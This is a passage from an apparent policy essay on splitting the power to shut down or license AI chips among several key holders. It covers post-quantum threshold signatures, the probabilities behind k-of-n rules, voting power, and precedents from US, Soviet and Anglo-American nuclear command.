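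Cryptographers have therefore been developing post-quantum signatures, based on problems that they believe quantum computers cannot solve efficiently. HAWK was a promising candidate. It had come through two rounds of expert review over two years and was one of nine schemes in the third round listed in NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets cryptographic standards for the US government.)

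Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on July 28, reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the model found a symmetry in the grid that nobody had exploited. The attack effectively halves the strength of a key. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The HAWK team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

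No chip relied on HAWK, and the larger versions meant for real use remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the lost strength but remove the efficiency that made HAWK attractive. The attack does not carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardizing. But in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green found it especially worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied known tools more thoroughly than people had. Green expects there is plenty more for AI to find in public-key cryptography, because it rests on a handful of neatly structured problems that too few people have studied.

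AI chips stay in use for years, so designers shouldn't count on a signature algorithm that looks safe when a chip is made still being safe when the chip is retired. According to Anthropic, in one year language models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. In Petrie's design, if the manufacturer hardwires the signature check as well as the public key, a broken algorithm could mean replacing the chips.

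To guard against a break in the signature algorithm, the chip could check signatures in updatable software and protect the updates with a signature scheme based on different mathematics. Hash-based signatures are a good choice because they depend only on the hash function, which has no neat mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit. The chip could also require signatures under two unrelated algorithms for every order, so that an attacker would have to break both. Each holder should then sign with both, because if three of five holders used one algorithm and two used the other, an attacker who broke the first could forge enough signatures for a 3-of-5 quorum.

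If the chips' signature algorithm can be replaced, whoever can install a new signature check can install one that accepts only their own key. Approving such an update should therefore require at least as many key holders as the most dangerous order the chips will accept.

### Post-quantum keys that a group can share

ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, also relies on lattices and is harder to split than a Schnorr signature. An ML-DSA signer must keep certain numbers small and discard any attempt in which they come out too large, since publishing it could leak information about the key. Lagrange weights can turn small numbers into very large ones, and the holders have to decide together whether to discard an attempt without revealing its contents. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes an older solution that hides the numbers in random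 noise, but this increases the signature to about 17 kilobytes, five times the normal size, and a standard ML-DSA checker will not accept it.

*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) presents a newer scheme that works for any number of holders and produces signatures that an unmodified checker accepts. One version relies on a secure hardware enclave, and the other assumes that most of the holders are honest. The honest-majority assumption is a limitation for oversight powers because a 4-of-5 rule should withstand three corrupt holders, and three of five is already a majority.

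Kao and Chang also prove that a class of compatible schemes leaks the private key after about 2^30 (roughly a billion) signatures. That is probably enough for shutdown orders, which should be rare, but operating licenses could use it up quickly. A million chips that each needed a new license daily would reach the limit in less than three years. If each of those chips had a thousand security blocks that needed separate licenses, a single round of renewals would nearly reach it.

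NIST is collecting threshold schemes for public study. By October 2026, teams had presented 60 previews in three phases, but NIST had not yet set deadlines for the full submissions. The previews include FROST, several threshold versions of ML-DSA, one of Falcon, and one of HAWK, whose preview is dated more than seven weeks after HAWK was withdrawn. The process will lead to a report that may recommend further steps (Brandao and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*), so an official standard is probably years away.

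The previews also include a way to split hash-based signatures, which would suit the keys that protect a chip's updates. *Haystack* (Kelsey, Lucks and Lang, 2026) describes how to do this for an existing scheme called LMS, and ordinary LMS checkers accept the resulting signatures. The key holders can use devices as simple as smart cards. Splitting the key also reduces a well-known danger of LMS, that a faulty device will use a one-time key twice, because several holders' devices would have to fail together. But the method needs a trusted dealer, so once again someone would see the whole key at the start.

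A designer who needs post-quantum protection today can avoid most of these difficulties by using multisignatures. Each holder creates an ordinary ML-DSA key, and the chip checks the signatures one by one. Three ML-DSA signatures take up about 10 kilobytes, compared with 192 bytes for three common Schnorr-type signatures. That may be a burden for the tiny circuits in Petrie's design, but a chip with a proper security processor should handle them easily.

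## How many key holders should there be, and how many must agree?

A chip can enforce a 2-of-3 rule as easily as a 7-of-9 rule, so cryptography doesn't determine which one to use. If k of n holders must agree, it takes k captured holders to misuse the power and n - k + 1 missing or unwilling ones to block it. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) describes the same limits in terms of keys: the group can survive k - 1 leaked keys and n - k lost ones.

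When k of n holders must agree, the numbers of captured and missing holders the rule can tolerate always add up to n - 1. With five holders, the total is four. A 3-of-5 rule tolerates two captured holders and two missing ones, while a 4-of-5 rule tolerates three captured and only one missing. Aarne and Petrie write that a state with n - k votes could block new chip rules, but that is one vote too few. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two refusals still leave the three willing signers needed for approval.

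### Five holders with invented odds

Suppose five people share the power to shut down an AI service. Each has a 10% chance of having been captured and a 5% chance of being unreachable when needed, and all these events are independent. Nobody knows the real odds, but these numbers show how fast the risks change with k, the number of people who must agree.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, misuse requires at least three captured holders. There are ten ways to pick three people out of five, and the chance that a given three are captured and the other two are not is 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.081%. The chance that exactly three are captured is therefore 0.81%, and including the chance of four or five brings the total to 0.86%. If each holder has a 5% chance of being unreachable, the same calculation gives a 0.12% chance that three or more are unreachable.

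| Signatures needed | Chance of misuse | Chance of failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

A single official with the same odds would misuse the power 10% of the time and be unreachable 5% of the time, so the 3-of-5 rule is much better on both counts. But misuse is four times as likely under a 1-of-5 rule as with a single official, and only slightly less likely under a 2-of-5 rule. Adding a sixth holder while still requiring two signatures raises the chance of misuse to 11%, higher than with one official. NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* similarly notes that every extra share of a split key is another target, and that when the threshold is low, attacking the group can be easier than attacking an ordinary key.

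The figures in the last column are too optimistic because they count only holders who are unreachable. A holder paid by an AI company would also refuse to sign an order against it. If every captured holder refuses, each of the five holders has a 14.5% chance of not signing, and the chance of failure rises to 2.4% under 3-of-5 and 54% under 5-of-5.

Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, look for the best threshold mathematically. Their bitcoin owner loses everything if he can't gather enough signatures, and half on average if both he and a thief can. They write the threshold as a fraction, τ = k/n, and assume that the owner can reach it with probability 1 - aτ²/2 and the thief with probability 1 - bτ²/2. The larger a or b is, the faster that person's chances fall as the threshold rises. The owner's expected loss is smallest at

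τ = √(1/a - 1/b).

With a = 1 and b = 2.5, the result is about 0.77, so for five holders the nearest rule is 4-of-5. Putting the keys in a safe raises b, which raises the best threshold. Better security makes each additional signature harder for the thief to get, so requiring more signatures adds more protection.

The formula is less useful for choosing actual numbers. It does not distinguish 2-of-3 from 4-of-6, yet with the odds above, the chance of misuse is 2.8% under the first and 0.13% under the second. It also assumes that stolen money and locked-up money are equally bad for the owner, but a country might consider a wrongful shutdown much worse than a late one, or the reverse.

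### When one faction fills several seats

The low numbers in the table depend on the key holders acting independently. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that one faction controls three of the five seats, perhaps because it won an election and made the appointments. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the chance of misuse becomes 5% + 95% × 0.86%, or about 5.8%. That is almost seven times as high as before, and nearly all of it comes from the faction.

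Adding holders does little to prevent misuse if one faction might fill a majority of the seats. With independent holders, requiring 5 of 9 to agree instead of 3 of 5 would cut the chance of misuse from 0.86% to 0.09%. But if the faction has a 5% chance of filling a majority in either case, the chance of misuse falls only from 5.8% to 5.1%. Keeping five holders and halving the faction's chance of a majority would lower it to 3.3%.

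A higher threshold reduces the risk of misuse more. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the faction also needs one of the two remaining holders to agree. If each has a 10% chance of agreeing, the overall chance of misuse drops to about 1%. But a faction with three seats can still block every order, including one to shut down its own dangerous project.

Who appoints the holders, who pays them and who can arrest them matter more than how many there are. Three holders chosen separately by a court, a legislature and a foreign government may be safer than nine whom one president can dismiss.

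Holders who differ can also make up for one another's weaknesses. *Asynchronous Authentication* (2023) gives a calculation for keys that each have a 1% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of leaking. Adding two keys that each had a 30% chance of leaking but no chance of being lost cut the chance of overall failure about tenfold. Similarly, an office with mediocre security but staff on duty day and night might be a useful partner for a well-guarded judge who is often out of reach.

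### When each signer relies on the others

Holders can also fail together without forming a faction, because each assumes that someone else has checked the order. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, raised this problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Experts had urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure.

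Sagan gave three reasons. The first is that an added part can make the whole system fail. An extra engine makes an aircraft less likely to lose all power, but makes it more likely that an engine will catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, an extra guard might be working for terrorists. The second is shirking, where each guard makes less effort because others are on duty. The third is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected.

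A k-of-n rule deals with part of the first problem, because one corrupt holder can't sign for the group. But one corrupt holder can still warn a company that a surprise shutdown is coming. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019) notes that the same system can have different thresholds for different kinds of security. In a 3-of-5 group, it takes three people to issue an order but only one to leak it, so every added holder makes a secret harder to keep.

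Shirking is a more serious problem for key holders, whose main job is to refuse bad orders. In Sagan's model, a guard working alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards stop 84% of attacks, but five stop only 56%, and six stop none. By the same figures, if three key holders must all sign and each spots a bad order 75% of the time, all three miss it in 1.6% of cases. If each relies on the others and spots it only 45% of the time, all three miss it in 17% of cases.

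Bunn (2004) pointed out in reply, in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, that those numbers are assumptions. If each new guard instead cuts everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the cut is 5%, the force soon reaches nearly 100% and stays there. Bunn added that a larger force makes two-person rules possible, and that one traitor matters much less among twenty guards than among five. He also noted that guards who feel hopelessly outgunned say they would run. A key holder under pressure from a president might likewise find it easier to refuse if others were refusing.

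Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated a guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, infiltration and shirking. An earlier version of the study assumed that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows, which makes infiltration easier. That assumption is plausible for a government that hurriedly appoints twenty key holders, but the simulation builds in Sagan's ideas, so it can't show how strong the effects are. At a 2017 CISAC panel, *Insider Threats*, Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn made them both realize how little good empirical work existed.

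The two later wrote the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* together. The guide cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. This is a good reason to vet key holders as carefully as the people they are supposed to restrain, though it doesn't show that hiring more guards increases theft.

A practical way to limit shirking is to give each holder a separate question to answer. One could check the technical evidence and another the legal basis, and each could publish a signed reason afterwards. A holder who knows nobody else is checking the evidence has less excuse not to check it.

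### Signing to stop and signing to continue

The examples so far concern signatures on a shutdown order. If chips instead need an operating license signed by k of n holders, any n - k + 1 holders can shut them down by refusing to sign. One refusal is enough under a 3-of-3 rule, while all three holders must refuse under a 1-of-3 rule.

A rule that all three powers must agree could therefore make a shutdown either hard or easy, so a proposal for AI chips has to specify what happens when nobody signs.

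When all five holders respond, a 3-of-5 rule gives the same result whether the chips need a shutdown order to stop or a license to keep running, since three holders can stop them by signing the order or refusing the license. An absent holder, however, counts against a shutdown in the first design and for it in the second. Suppose two holders want a shutdown, two oppose it and the fifth is unreachable. Neither an order nor a license would get three signatures, so the chips would keep running under the first design and stop under the second.

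Frequent renewals make accidental shutdowns much more likely. With the earlier odds, a 3-of-5 group fails to sign 0.12% of the time. If it had to renew licenses every day, and failures on different days were independent, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be about one in three. The group could instead issue a new 30-day license every day, so that a few missed days would not cause a shutdown. But then deliberately shutting the system down by refusing to sign would take up to 30 days, which is far too long in an emergency.

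Key holders can also refuse to sign as a way to bargain. Aarne and Petrie observe that if three states hold keys and two must sign to keep the chips running, two of the states could refuse until the third meets their demands.

### Votes without influence

States or agencies may want unequal numbers of votes, but this can leave a holder with votes that never affect the result. Suppose two large states have two votes each, a small state has one, and a decision needs four. The small state can never change the result, because the two large states have four votes without it, and either one has only three with it.

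The Banzhaf index measures this kind of influence. A holder's index is the share of all possible combinations of the other holders' yes and no votes in which that holder's vote decides the outcome. The small state's index is 0 out of 4. Each large state's is 2 out of 4, because its vote is decisive whenever the other large state votes yes.

The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, used such a rule from 1958 to 1972. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each in its Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Many decisions needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could change the outcome only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Luxembourg's index was therefore 0 out of 32, compared with 10 for Germany and 6 for Belgium.

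*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) argues that the country had more influence than this suggests. When the Council acted without a proposal from the European Commission, at least four of the six states also had to agree. Luxembourg's vote was then decisive in one case, when the three large states were the only others in favor. Luxembourg also cooperated closely with Belgium and the Netherlands. If these three countries had always decided their position by majority and voted together, Luxembourg's index would have risen to 6 out of 32, the same as Belgium's.

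The index depends on who votes with whom, which the chip can't detect. Designers should calculate it for the alliances they expect as well as for independent voters. For a small state, requiring a minimum number of states to agree is probably safer than negotiating for one more vote.

### Different acts, different thresholds

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave a general account of how to choose a threshold in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. For someone who will belong to the group, the best voting rule minimizes the sum of the harm they can expect from decisions that go against them and the time and effort of reaching agreement. The expected harm falls as more people have to agree, reaching zero when everyone must, while the time and effort rise.

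The difficulty of reaching agreement rises especially steeply near unanimity. If an order needs three of five signatures and one holder makes an outrageous demand, the others can get a different holder to sign, but if it needs all five, nobody can replace that holder, who can try to claim most of the benefit of the deal. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock accept that a dictator is the most efficient decision-maker if only the effort of bargaining counts. People who would let one secretary shut down a model because it is faster are making essentially the same argument.

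The harm from a mistaken decision and the harm from delay differ from one act to another, so the thresholds should too. A three-day pause of a model that is attacking hospitals does limited harm if it is a mistake, while every hour of delay could do serious harm, so two signatures out of five might be enough. Permanently revoking a company's license can wait a week and could ruin the company, so four would be more sensible. Buchanan and Tullock similarly expect people to demand near-unanimity before a group can take away established rights.

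They consider 51% agreement not much better than 49%, but the halfway mark matters for signed orders. Under a 2-of-5 rule, two holders could validly order a shutdown while two others validly ordered a restart. If every order needs at least three signatures, any two orders must share a signer, who would have to approve both. If an emergency pause has a low threshold, lifting it therefore needs a higher one, or there must be a rule for which order takes precedence.

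Buchanan and Tullock also expect people to accept a lower threshold for rules that apply to everyone, because a majority can't easily use such rules to single out a victim. By that reasoning, a safety rule for all AI chips would need fewer signatures than an order against one company. But a general rule can still target one party, and Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority of states could slow down a type of chip that mainly one state uses.

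The analysis assumes that people choosing the rule don't know who will later win or lose under it. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that the analysis has little relevance where people can predict permanent coalitions and one coalition has a clear advantage from the start. A state that expects a rival alliance to outvote it every time has good reason to insist on a veto, however much delay that causes.

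## Does nuclear command stop one leader from acting alone?

The US president can decide alone to launch a land-based nuclear missile, although it takes at least four officers to fire it. People who design controls for AI often borrow from nuclear command, which is among the most elaborate systems ever built for keeping a dangerous power out of the wrong hands. But most of its safeguards restrain the people who carry out an order, not the person who gives it.

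### From the president to the missile crew

The US president can order a nuclear strike without agreement from the defense secretary, senior generals or Congress, and can ignore advice or never ask for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). A president considering a strike would normally discuss it with the defense secretary and senior generals on a secure call. A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase, the "football", that holds prepared strike plans.

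To order a launch, the president reads out a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", which proves the president's identity to the Pentagon's command center. The card cannot unlock a weapon. The command center and its backups hold the unlock codes (Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*). The center then sends the launch crews an encrypted message containing the war plan, the launch time, an authentication code and an unlock code. According to Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, the message is about 150 characters long and could go out within a minute. Senior commanders receive it at the same moment as the crews, and Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher, thinks any attempt to cancel it would almost certainly come too late.

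Two officers work in each underground Minuteman launch center. At the start of a shift, each puts their own padlock on the steel box that holds the launch keys, so neither can get the keys alone, according to the National Park Service's *Missileers*. When an order arrives, they compare its authentication code with a sealed copy in their safe. A match shows that the message came from a real command center. They turn their two keys only after the codes match. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* says the key slots are 12 feet apart.

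When a missile crew turns its keys, it casts only one vote to launch. Five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and any two votes launch them. This 2-of-5 rule stops a single rogue crew from firing, but it also makes a launch hard to block by refusing. Knight-Boyle points out that three whole crews, six officers in all, could refuse and the missiles would still fly. To block a launch, at least one officer in each of four crews would have to refuse, and even then an airborne command center might supply the missing vote. A submarine has no second crew, so four of its own officers, including the captain, have to take part in a launch.

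A crew in a bunker could hardly check anything beyond authenticity, because it has almost no information about why the president gave the order.

### Locks that took 35 years to install

In the 1950s, little except military discipline kept an officer who had a nuclear weapon from using it. Permissive action links (PALs) changed this by separating possession of a weapon from the ability to arm it. The United States had spread nuclear weapons across Europe, where an unstable ally or an advancing Soviet army might seize them, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for all of them. Officials also worried about their own generals. One officer later recalled that the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, knew he could launch the force himself under certain conditions.

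The armed forces resisted the locks, partly because a faulty lock or a missing code could leave them with useless weapons in a war. Blair dates the locks on the main long-range forces to 1970 for bombers, 1977 for silo missiles and 1997 for submarines. For decades, a submarine crew that had lost contact with its commanders could therefore still have launched, and only its own officers could have stopped it.

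Even an installed lock can be a formality. Blair also said that Strategic Air Command kept all its Minuteman codes set to eight zeros until 1977 because it feared that codes would not reach the crews in time. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile. This may not contradict Blair, who was describing how crews set the locks in peacetime.

A PAL is no obstacle to the president in any case, because the command center sends the unlock code along with the order.

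### Major Hering's question

Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, raised this gap in late 1973 while training as a Minuteman officer. He asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". The Watergate scandal was then threatening Richard Nixon's presidency. The Air Force pulled Hering from training and moved to discharge him for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership". At his appeal, the Air Force argued that a launch officer had no need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. The board ruled against him, and he left the Air Force in 1975.

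The Air Force treated him badly, but its position had some logic, because letting every launch officer weigh the president's reasons would give soldiers back a decision that presidents had taken from them. Sole authority began as a restraint on the military, and Knight-Boyle traces it to August 1945. President Truman had not personally issued the order to bomb Hiroshima. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it, and the general who ran the bomb project described Truman's part as "noninterference". The day after the Nagasaki bombing, with a third bomb about a week from being ready, Truman ordered that nobody use it without his express authority. In 1948 he said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one, and that September the National Security Council made the president's control formal policy.

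Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, distinguish the authority to order a launch from the ability to carry one out. The two-person rule divides the ability, which makes it more likely that weapons fire only when the proper authority orders it. They add that "two-person rule" can mean two people physically acting together, an official who must be present to verify an order, or separate chains of command for missiles and warheads. None of these arrangements necessarily gives the people involved a say in whether to launch.

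Robert Kehler, a retired general who led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called out of the blue to order a strike, senior officers would ask why, bring in advisers and refuse if the order was illegal. Blair finds such assurances unconvincing because they don't cover orders that are terrible but legal, and because they depend on disobedience from people trained to obey. The two men may be picturing different situations. A sudden order would certainly raise questions in peacetime but might not during a war. Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle there isn't much protection against a president "being erratic in a war".

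Officials have sometimes improvised a second check on a president's launch order. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told officers to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a launch order from President Nixon. Around the time of the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, asked officers to call him if President Trump gave such an order. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had any legal power to stop a launch, and the officers could have ignored them both.

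### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and must never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never" dilemma. Many controls that serve one aim make the other harder to achieve. A lock that stops a rogue colonel will also stop a loyal one if everyone who knows the code is dead. The Minuteman voting rule balances the two aims by preventing any one crew from launching while still working if an attack destroys three of the five launch centers.

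In the 1950s the United States leaned toward "always". It had almost no early warning and no quick way to send an order, so a Soviet strike might have killed the president before he could respond. President Eisenhower therefore gave commanders permission in advance, which is called pre-delegation. In April 1956 he allowed air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. Instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time to consult him or could not reach him.

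Pre-delegation gives an enemy less reason to attack the leadership, because killing the president no longer prevents retaliation. But it also lets any of several people use a power that one person had held, and no equipment enforced the condition for using it. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. A failed telephone line could have been enough to make the president unreachable.

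Standing orders from the same period went further, calling for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. In October 1968, every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson recommended changing these orders, and he did. Later presidents cut back pre-delegation as warning systems and communications improved. The last formal grant, which let the head of North American air defense use low-yield weapons under strict conditions, appears to have ended in 1992.

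### Giving someone else a veto

Dumbacher observes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that reformers now worry less about a rogue colonel than about a president ordering an unwise first strike. In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017) propose requiring the defense secretary to certify that a first-strike order came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. Either official could delegate this task, and the requirement would lapse if an enemy attacked.

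They present this partly as a way to get presidents' orders obeyed. An officer who receives a bizarre order today has to choose between insubordination and a possible catastrophe. Under their rule, two certificates would settle the officer's doubts, and a missing one would be a lawful reason to refuse. However, only the attorney general's certificate resembles concurrence, and it covers only the order's legality. The defense secretary would be confirming who gave the order, as the biscuit does.

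Lewis and Tertrais found that even officials disagree about whether the defense secretary is a check on launch orders, although many people think so. A former acting undersecretary of defense testified in 2017 that a launch order goes through the secretary, but William Perry, a former defense secretary, said that it does not necessarily do so and that the secretary could not stop it anyway.

Other proposals put the second decision further from the president. A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and specifically authorized the strike. Lieu's AI bill would let one secretary order a shutdown, but the two positions can be reconciled because a shutdown, unlike a missile launch, can be reversed. Representative Scott Peters introduced a bill in May 2025 that would require the defense secretary to certify to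 Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. A plan by Gronlund, Wright and Fetter, described by the Union of Concerned Scientists, would instead require the agreement of the vice president and the speaker of the House. Both are elected and already next in line to command the nuclear forces, and the president can't fire either of them, unlike the defense secretary or the attorney general.

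Opponents say that a second approval would take too long. This argument is powerful for retaliation, since Blair reports that a president might have six minutes or less to decide, but most of the proposals exempt retaliation. The exemption requires somebody to decide whether an attack is under way, and Knight-Boyle warns that a dispute over this could confuse the chain of command at the worst possible time. Blair adds that Congress might be unable to act soon enough if North Korea seemed about to strike.

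A separate objection is that limiting the president's authority could weaken deterrence. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, stresses that the existing system has helped deter the use of nuclear weapons for more than seventy years. That may well be true, but we can't tell from the record how much the president's freedom to strike first without anyone's consent contributed, because the United States has not tried the alternative. Allies who rely on American protection might still see new limits on first use as a weaker commitment to defend them.

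The constitutional objection is harder to answer. The president is commander in chief, and Knight-Boyle considers it legally doubtful and undemocratic to let an unelected official overrule an elected one. Betts and Waxman respond that certification helps ensure that the president's commands are properly carried out. This argument works well for a forged order but less well for a genuine one that the attorney general has blocked. Blair suggests avoiding the dispute by having Congress withhold money for new nuclear weapons until the executive branch adds the extra people itself.

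Knight-Boyle also has practical doubts. A defense secretary is a poor check on the president who appointed them, and might be dead or unreachable in a crisis. Requiring consent from any one of several officials would solve the problem of availability but weaken the check further, because the president would need to find only one willing official. Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement available while nuclear weapons exist, and sees this as an argument for eliminating them. Dumbacher considers the bills unlikely to pass.

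### Three briefcases in Moscow

Many nuclear states, though not the United States, give a defense minister or military chief an important role in launch decisions, according to War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake*. The Soviet Union had three nuclear briefcases, one each for the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each briefcase was a terminal for authorizing the use of nuclear weapons, with safeguards to keep any one of the three men from launching alone.

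In August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, while he was on vacation in Crimea. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates testimony that prosecutors later collected. The officers minding Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase were in a guesthouse about 100 meters from where he was staying. At 4:32 p.m. on August 18, they lost every connection except a radio telephone to a local exchange. They heard from the exchange that there had been a breakdown, and soon after five it stopped answering. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the senior officer on duty that the equipment was supposed to be off, that this would last 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew about it. The next morning the officer's superiors in Moscow heard that a rock slide had damaged the cable.

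The plotters did not need to break a code because the KGB, the Soviet security service, ran the president's telephone lines and guarded his gates, and its chairman was one of them. On August 19 the General Staff ordered the briefcase crew back to Moscow. The crew flew there on the president's plane, carrying a terminal whose memory had been erased.

Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov, who supported the coup, had one of the two remaining briefcases, and Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, had the other. Tsypkin counts Moiseyev as a supporter too, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) noted in a correction that this had not been established, and when Gorbachev made him defense minister on August 22, he said it was untrue. If Tsypkin is right, the plotters had two of the three holders on their side from the start. Key holders who look independent always carry this risk.

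Tsypkin says operators in Moscow deactivated both of these devices after Gorbachev's vanished. The heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force doubted that the coup would succeed and reportedly agreed among themselves to keep the plotters from sending orders to the nuclear forces. Moiseyev, however, told an Italian newspaper that he himself had changed the codes and made all three briefcases useless, according to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*.

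It is still unclear whether anyone could have launched during those three days. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, whose unit looked after the president's briefcase, testified that disconnecting it disabled the whole command system. Valentin Stepankov, the prosecutor who gathered that testimony, concluded that the generals had been able to launch without the briefcase all along. A senior official in charge of the Soviet arms industry also said that the General Staff could retaliate without the president.

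They may have been describing different controls. The briefcases carried authorization, but firing a missile also took separate enabling codes, which the military held. An analyst told The Moscow Times that most of the weapons could physically be enabled without authorization. If so, the right to give an order was divided among the three briefcases, but the generals could physically act without one. Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about this in Moscow on September 2 and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021). Outsiders know little more about the present system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* reports that the same three Russian officials have access to the codes, and that it is unclear whether a launch requires all three.

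### What carries over to AI

The American record is good evidence that two-person rules and locks can restrain subordinates. It provides very little evidence about whether a second official's consent can restrain a leader, because the United States has never required such consent. The two launch keys are therefore the wrong precedent for splitting an AI shutdown power between a minister and a judge, since they restrain the launch crew rather than the president.

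Signing keys could let the people who hold them decide whether an order takes effect, if AI chips obeyed only orders signed by three of five independent holders. US nuclear command does not attempt this. The officers who hold the unlock codes have to release them when the president gives a lawful order. The Soviet case shows why the same people have to hold the codes and make the decisions, for software updates as well as for orders.

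The coup also shows that key holders who depend on one ministry for their communications, guards and offices can be prevented from voting even while they still hold their keys. Russia's leaders seem to have learned this. President Yeltsin broke up the KGB. President Putin later put much of it back together but kept his bodyguards and communications outside it.

Pre-delegation will tempt AI overseers for the same reason it tempted Eisenhower. But if one official may order a shutdown whenever the other key holders can't be reached, an ambitious official has a motive to make them unreachable. It would be safer to let the official order only a brief pause that ends automatically unless the others confirm it.

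The strongest arguments for sole nuclear authority are much weaker when applied to AI. A decision to license a model can take weeks, and making it faster would not deter an enemy. An emergency shutdown does need speed, but a mistaken one can usually be reversed. Congress would also be creating the power by statute, not limiting one that the Constitution gives the president as commander in chief. It could therefore probably attach conditions more freely, though a president might still object to sharing the power with people outside the executive branch.

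Nuclear locks have a major advantage that chip locks would lack, because soldiers guard the weapons around the clock and their careers depend on never using one without an order. An AI company or a hostile government could keep thousands of chips in its own building for years, with skilled engineers and a strong incentive to get around the controls.

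## What happened when two governments or organizations each held a key?

Launching a Thor nuclear missile from England took two keys, as launching a Minuteman does, but the officers holding Thor's keys answered to different governments. From 1993 to 1995, the United Nations and NATO shared control of air strikes in Bosnia in much the same way. Nobody ever ordered a Thor launch, so Bosnia is much better evidence of how two independent keyholders behave when asked to act.

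### A British key and an American key

Britain and the United States signed an agreement in February 1958 for Royal Air Force crews to operate 60 Thor missiles with a range of 1,500 miles. The warheads would stay under American control because of a US law, the McMahon Act, according to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*.

Any launch would be "a matter for joint decision by the two governments". Prime Minister Harold Macmillan's government also wanted visible proof of this, because the Labour opposition was attacking it for having so little control over American nuclear operations in Britain. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) recounts that British negotiators asked for a clause on missiles at US bases that would "at least appear to give the UK some physical control".

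A launch order would have traveled down two chains of command at once, one from the US Strategic Air Command through an American air division to the missile squadrons, and the other from the Air Ministry in London through RAF Bomber Command. The crew would have taken about 15 minutes to check the targeting data, roll back the shelter, raise the missile and fuel it. Once authenticated launch codes arrived, the British key would have started the launch and the American key armed the warhead.

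The British veto was reliable. Only one American serviceman took part in the launch procedure, and Twigge and Scott find it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have fired a missile without the RAF crew.

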